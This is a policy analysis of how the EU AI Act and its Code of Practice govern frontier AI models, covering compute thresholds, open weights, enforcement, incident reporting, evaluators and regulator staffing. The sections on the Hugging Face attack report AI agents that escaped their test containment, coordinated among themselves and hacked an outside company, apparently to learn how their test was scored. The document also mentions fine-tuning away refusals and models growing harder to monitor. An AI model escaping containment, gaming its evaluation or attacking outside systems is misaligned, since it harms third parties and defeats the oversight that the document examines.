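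No such duty seems to apply, because Article 55 covers only general-purpose models. Under the Commission's working test, a general-purpose model must have used more than 10²³ operations in training and must generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins instead. The Commission also lists models of "physical systems" among its examples of what may fall outside the rules. Yet the Act's criteria for designating models with systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, so legislators had apparently considered models like ESM3.

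Qureshi and colleagues treat language as the main obstacle because they believe that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure is probably a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹, so the model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach their number. The figure fits the largest version much better. If it belongs to that version, the smallest one, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the test, and dropping the language requirement would not be enough to cover it.

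They propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 under the existing Act.
- It could revise its guidelines to include models that perform many different tasks within one field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or the proposed Biotech Act.

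Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably together with new guidelines. The existing guidelines leave some room for this, because a model that fails the working test can still count if it is exceptionally versatile. But calling a protein model "general-purpose" stretches the term, and a test of breadth within one field could bring in harmless scientific models too. Their developers would then have to comply with the Act's copyright rules and possibly its documentation rules. An amendment would be slower but would address the actual concern, that a narrow model can be dangerous.

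### Whether capability should be enough

Hacker and colleagues reject capability as the basis for systemic risk. They would instead consider how widely harm could spread, whether it would damage institutions as well as individuals, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether one failure could set off others. A threshold based on computation would miss a modest model built into critical infrastructure, which might score highly on all four criteria, but cover a huge model with few users, which might not.

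The Act's definition gives this argument some support, because a systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. If Larch offered one of the world's most capable models to only 50 laboratories, it could claim that the model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk.

The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that such cases may exist, but treats them as exceptions that the company must prove. It also rules out the most obvious argument for escaping classification, that the company has safeguards, because the underlying risk remains and the safeguards are part of how the company meets its duty. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid supervision of its safeguards merely by claiming that they worked. The guidelines do not discuss models with very few users, but officials would probably also reject an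 argument based on Larch's short customer list, because the list looks a lot like a safeguard.

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can designate a less capable model with a wide reach if its "capabilities or impact" are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This answers part of the criticism, but it does not help with harms that arise from several models acting at once. For example, if many banks use similar models, those models might all sell at the same time and deepen a market crash, a risk that no provider could find by assessing its own model.

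### Changes after the main training run

After a model is released, other people can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the change is significant. As a guide, it counts a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training computation.

For Larch's model, which was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 4 × 10²⁴, or about 6.7 trillion extra tokens. A criminal who fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would use 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is one 200,000th of the original total. The rule works reasonably well for changes that add new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but badly for changes that remove safeguards, which may take very little.

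A lower limit would hardly stop criminals, and it would place legal duties on thousands of businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. It is better to make the original developer anticipate the problem. The Code does this by requiring signatories' safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, among other pressures.

A model can also improve without further training if it gets new tools or more computing time for each answer, neither of which adds to the count of training operations. Under the European Commission's Code, companies can schedule extra tests for when these changes happen, but this helps only with models that the law already covers. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could become much more useful to an attacker after release and still not cross the threshold.

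Models that never reach the market are harder to classify. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that only speeds up the company's own research might fall outside the Act, whereas California requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks. But if the company intends to release the model, the Act's duties begin with the main training run, so they could apply to an incident during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

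### Open-weight models

Filters and account checks don't protect copies of a model that other people run, and anyone who has the parameters can train away its refusals. If somebody later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can't delete the thousands of copies that others have downloaded, so the Code's option of withdrawing or recalling a model is of little use.

The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork if they have a free licence and access is free of charge. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, so their developers have the same duties whether or not the model is open. The Code suggests holding back a model's parameters at first as one safeguard. A developer that plans to publish them should logically need a wider safety margin, since it cannot correct its mistakes afterwards.

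Legal responsibility for a model can fall on a company that did not train it and may know little about it. Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model with systemic risk under a licence that clearly excludes the EU. If a small Spanish company builds the model into a product anyway and sells it in Europe, the European Commission would regard the Spanish company as the model's provider, and the Spanish company would have to assess the model's risks.

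Supporters of open models have good arguments. The Act's recitals say that these models contribute to research, innovation and growth. Outside researchers can examine them without asking permission. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, and no supplier can suddenly cut off the hospital's access. These benefits are largest when the model is useful but not exceptionally dangerous, which is true of most open models.

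The argument over the most capable models depends partly on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. If an open model reaches a dangerous ability nine months after Larch's closed model, Larch's filters give software companies and DNA suppliers nine months to improve their defences, but the filters achieve much less if the gap is six weeks. Supporters of openness conclude that restricting European developers is pointless when somebody abroad will soon publish an equivalent. This is persuasive when an equivalent open model already exists, but not for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because its release makes that ability openly available.

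A single open release can also affect other companies' duties, because the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft stop applying once a more capable model is available to download. The exemption compares general capability, so it could leave a model with a specialised danger unprotected, such as one that is weaker overall than a downloadable model but better at biology.

### Revising the threshold and the Code

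Several bodies can update the EU's rules, and some of them can act much faster than others:

| Rule | Who can change it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The 10²⁵ threshold | The Commission, by a delegated act | Under review in 2026, but with no commitment to change it as of April |
| The one-third rule and the method of counting | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Published in July 2025 |
| The Code | The AI Office, which reviews it at least every two years | First review due by July 2027 |
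| The Act itself | The European Parliament and the member states | Amended in July 2026, with later dates for high-risk systems |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and lets it add benchmarks. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without passing a new one. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, also supports revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

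The Commission had planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed the review of the threshold as a priority for 2026, but gave lower priority to legislation on the criteria for systemic risk and on codes of practice. This order is a little awkward, because better criteria would make the exact threshold less important. Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026 experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

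The delay is easier to understand given the trade-off in raising the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁶ would match the American laws and exempt companies whose models have fallen behind. But more efficient training keeps lowering the computation that a dangerous ability requires, so the higher threshold would also miss models as dangerous as those the law originally covered. No single threshold can identify both the most advanced models and every model above a fixed level of danger. The Act is mainly designed to identify the most advanced models. A government more concerned about models that could help people make pathogens would need a separate test for that ability.

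The chairs wanted regular reviews of the Code, so that companies could plan for them, and a procedure for immediate changes in rare emergencies. They also asked the AI Office to publish guidance between reviews and to set up a unit to follow new developments, since nobody there had that job. In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up. Arab 48 reports that she pointed to its coverage of a model's whole life and to advice from a panel of 60 scientific experts. Advice will help only if officials act on it, and their record on the threshold is discouraging so far.

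### Waiting for standards

Legal duties can be delayed when companies have no agreed technical method for meeting them, as happened with the EU's rules on high-risk uses of AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators did so partly because harmonised standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* also says the postponement allows time to prepare the standards and other support. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

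The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time, partly because the EU didn't wait for a standard and relied on the Code, which took about nine months to write. The European Commission lists only the Code and companies' own methods as ways to show compliance, so companies still appear to lack the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give them.

That presumption could also protect outdated methods, such as a biology test that models had already learned to pass. Standards bodies could reduce this danger by concentrating on practices that change slowly, such as keeping records, reporting uncertainty and documenting tests so that others can repeat them. The AI Office could then publish the tests themselves as guidance and replace them when they stopped working.

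## Whether regulators can check what companies claim

Updating the rules achieves little if officials can't tell whether companies follow them. Under the Code, a company writes its own safety framework, tests its model and reports the results. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to challenge those reports. Its first known cases concern incidents during companies' internal testing, which outsiders rarely see.

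### What the Commission can demand

The Commission acts through the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) and Mondaq describe its powers, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

1. **Information requests.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, officials can require documents and any other information they need to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
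2. **Evaluations.** If the answers are insufficient, officials can test the model themselves under Article 92, and the company must give them access.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
4. **Market restrictions.** In serious cases it can limit a model's availability in the EU.
5. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

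The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, even if it has not tested the company's model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at 3% or €15 million. Mondaq's figure matches Article 101, which sets a single maximum for all breaches by model providers, including ignored requests and refused access. For a large company, this maximum is three times Lawfare's figure, which makes ignoring a request less attractive.

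A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets detailed rules for evaluations and fines. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation specifies how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. It also lets a company see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

Officials may find it harder to look inside a company. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview staff. But Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that developed its underlying model. If Mondaq is right, officials investigating only the model rely mainly on documents, access to the model and tips.

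Regulators can get tips from several sources. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as the Code's chairs had recommended. Businesses that build on a model can file complaints about its provider. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission's scientific panel can issue an alert by simple majority, and an alert allows officials to use their powers.

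### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already been contacted. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* dates to that weekend.

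Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, the widely reported figure of 30 companies mostly reflects copyright and transparency enforcement, so it is a poor guide to how many companies have models with systemic risk.

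In October the inquiry turned to particular incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient.

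In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

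These are all uses of the mildest power. They show that officials are willing to ask questions, and to ask again when they dislike the answers, but they do not yet show that officials can establish the facts independently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) records that no customer data was stolen.

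Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and its role was public by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

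Authorities learned of OpenAI's role in different ways:

- **The European Commission** heard from OpenAI privately before the news was public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They gave no date, but if OpenAI told them only after reaching its own conclusion, it did so on 20 or 21 July.
- **Members of Congress** responded within two days of OpenAI's public disclosure by introducing two bills, including the FRONTIER Act, as UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) recounts.
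- **State attorneys general** sought evidence afterwards. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later issued a subpoena, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Outsiders have a harder time finding out whether OpenAI filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. Secrecy also made the EU look passive. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a small-business group that described Europe's response as "silence", although the Commission had already been in contact with OpenAI.

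### Whether the AI Act covered the attack

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

The Commission reads the Act differently. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

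The official's reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to protect experiments, not to leave outsiders unprotected when an experiment goes wrong. Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, though legislators probably had planned trials in mind. But if the Act applies only once a model escapes, it imposes no duty to prevent the escape, even though safeguards would be most useful beforehand.

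The Commission could also point to its guidelines, which say that the duties begin with the main training run of a model meant for the market. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to sell this one. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to customers, also took part in the attack. If that model was already on the EU market in July, the Commission could base part of its case on it. A court may have to decide.

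### What each reporting deadline would have required

| Rule | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| The Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
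| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the European Commission's Code, the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. New York's rule, had it been in force, would have required a report by about 23 July, and California's by 4 August.

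The two state deadlines apply only if the attack was a "critical safety incident". LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" that the attack triggered a duty to report under the state laws. The attack may have done too little harm to qualify. The Code's category is much easier to apply, because a cyberattack on another company is plainly a serious breach.

OpenAI's private briefing reached the Commission in time, but may not have contained everything the Code requires. A first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

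Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident have a serious weakness, because they give more time to companies that monitor their models poorly. The Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong. It also treats near misses (situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't) as possible reasons to reassess the safety framework or update the Model Report, but it sets no separate deadline for reporting them. If OpenAI's earlier warning signs were near misses, the company might have had to act on them but not to report them promptly to officials. Discovery can also take a long time. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April.

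A model can also behave alarmingly without doing much measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a report OpenAI filed after its agents took over the site. Nothing was stolen, and it is unclear which reporting deadline applied, if any. A duty to report escapes from test environments, whatever the damage, would fill this gap and warn officials earlier.

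Laseter, quoted by UVA Darden, worries that badly designed rules might discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. This possible drawback of strict duties is a reason to protect companies that report promptly, and the Code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But it is a weaker reason to rely on voluntary reports alone, because companies have the most to lose by disclosing the incidents officials most need to know about.

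### Outside evaluators and the exemption

External evaluators can check a company's claims before it releases a model. The Code requires companies to have suitable independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the companies' own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

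An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company doesn't control its conclusions. The definition leaves unclear when a company's fees make an evaluator financially dependent. An evaluator can afford to lose one client out of fifty, but probably not a developer that provides 70% of its income. A regulator could limit the share of income an evaluator gets from any one developer, but there are so few frontier developers that a strict limit might leave hardly any eligible evaluators.

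The company must give outside evaluators the same kind of access and resources as its own testers, including a record of the model's reasoning where appropriate. It can't store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass their tests. It must include any available report from an outside evaluator in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality, and explain why it chose that evaluator.

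A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it can't find a suitable evaluator. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical signatory, advertises for 20 business days for an evaluator with expertise in pathogens. It promptly notifies the candidates it has identified, but none is both qualified and available. Larch can then go ahead with only its own tests. It must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, for instance by widening its safety margin, and it must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report.

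The exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, since a shortage could otherwise block every release. But Larch could reduce its chances of finding one by offering a low fee, demanding harsh confidentiality terms or advertising when the best evaluators are busy. The Code's requirement of "early search efforts" gives officials some grounds to object, but no minimum fee or model contract to compare with Larch's offer. If the AI Office kept a list of qualified evaluators and their availability, it could check whether Larch had really searched.

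Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen included independent evaluators among the organisations whose agents had got out of control. More outside testing means that dangerous models have to be contained in more places, so evaluators need security checks too.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Evaluators test what a model can do, while auditors check whether the company did what it promised. The Hugging Face attack was largely a failure of containment and monitoring, which an evaluator given the finished model a month before release might never see. An auditor could ask who received the early warnings and why nobody stopped the tests.

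An auditor needs independence, access and competence, and it is hard to find one with all three. An accounting firm may be independent and understand internal controls but be unable to judge a test for dangerous biological capabilities. People who can judge such a test have often worked for the developers or hope to. A government specialist may be independent and competent but needs legal powers to see companies' internal records.

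Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the signatories of the White House Accord have promised outside checks without legal force. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. Companies would then have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let the public report misconduct. A register would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but registration alone doesn't prove that an auditor understands frontier models.

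In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see failed tests and ignored warnings as they happen, well before a Model Report is due. But a company that can remove evaluators, or stop them from contacting officials, keeps control over what outsiders learn. Evaluators may also grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day.

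The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. Auditors of the Code can use it to check whether a company has given somebody the job of challenging a release, but not whether that person's objections ever change a decision.

### Whether companies have changed their practice

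A study of compliance could use the same criteria to compare what each company did before and after the duties began in August 2025. Two researchers would score each document separately to show how much the scores depended on judgement. For California, they could use published frameworks and transparency reports. For the EU, the most informative documents are the full Model Reports, which companies send to the AI Office but don't have to publish. Scores based on public summaries might depend more on how well a company writes than on the quality of its safety work.

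A year after the duties began, the Commission still had to ask more than 30 companies for proper summaries of their training data. This suggests weak compliance with one of the simpler duties, but some of those companies may not have broken the rules, because models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The requests also show little about safety practice at the leading developers, most of which have signed the Code.

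Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, which may mean the rules have changed behaviour. But they might have done so anyway to keep the goodwill of a regulator that was about to gain the power to fine them. OpenAI's missed warnings are evidence against a change in behaviour, since its duties as a provider had applied for almost a year and it had signed the Code. The attack doesn't prove that the Code had no effect, because nobody knows how the company would have behaved without it.

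Mätzler describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative", so companies had little reason to fear penalties until then. A comparison that ended in July would measure the effect of having duties but not of enforcing them.

### Duties that rest on self-declaration

In November 2026, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the member states' leaders. The signatories included The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including figures on computation and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its information requests with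 evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

The argument about computation is strong because a company's own estimate largely determines whether it notifies the Commission. If Larch reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure is 2 × 10²⁵, it avoids every duty in Article 55 unless someone finds out. Officials could compare its estimate with records of how many chips it used and for how long. They could also ask its cloud provider for invoices, but a company that owns its data centres has no outside record of this kind.

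Evaluation results are harder to verify from documents. Suppose the scoring was wrong in 10% of Larch's test runs. If its Model Report contains only the required minimum of five random samples per evaluation, there is about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none comes from a wrongly scored run, so officials would probably miss the problem. With 30 samples, that chance would fall to about 4%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but Larch selects them, and officials would need the complete records to confirm that the selection was random.

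Genuine samples wouldn't reveal a test that the company ran but didn't report. If Larch tried four versions of a biology test and reported only the one with the lowest score, every sample from that version could be genuine. The Code requires companies to report all results relevant to understanding the risk, so this would be a breach, but officials would need internal records or a whistleblower to discover it. Requiring companies to register important tests in advance, as medical researchers do with trials, would make missing results easier to spot.

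Article 92 lets the Commission check claims more directly, by having its officials or experts test the model themselves. They don't have to repeat every evaluation. If they chose a few at random after the company had submitted its report, the company would have a reason to report all of them accurately. But a new test can show only what the model does now, not what a manager knew before a release or whether an internal model escaped three months earlier.

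The letter therefore identifies a real weakness, though "self-declaration" slightly understates the existing checks. Companies can be fined heavily for a false or misleading answer to a formal request, and the Code requires outside evaluators in many cases. These checks become credible when officials use them, and by late November the only publicly reported steps against OpenAI and Anthropic were requests for information.

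### Staff

Checking reports, running evaluations and investigating incidents all require specialists. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026:

| | July 2026 | Chairs' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 38 | 100 |
| All staff | 145 | 200 for implementing the Act |

The AI safety team had 38% of the people the chairs thought it needed. The regulation and compliance team had another 34 people. The totals in the last row are only roughly comparable, because some AI Office staff promote innovation instead of enforcing rules. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI estimated that only about 35 people in the whole office worked on enforcement.

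The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. AP describes them as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if every new post went to the safety team, the team would have 76 people, about three-quarters of the recommended number.

If 15 providers had models with systemic risk, the present team would have two to three people for each. That might be enough to read their reports carefully, but probably not to run large evaluations and investigate several incidents at once. Outside experts can help with testing, though they may have the same ties to companies as other evaluators. Touzet wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems sensible with so few staff, but it would leave the other providers largely unchecked.

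The chairs also urged the Commission to recruit faster and pay technical specialists more, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The institute has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no rules to enforce. The EU has strong legal powers but may lack the specialists to use them. A company that disputes a finding about its model will usually know far more about that model than the officials who made the finding.
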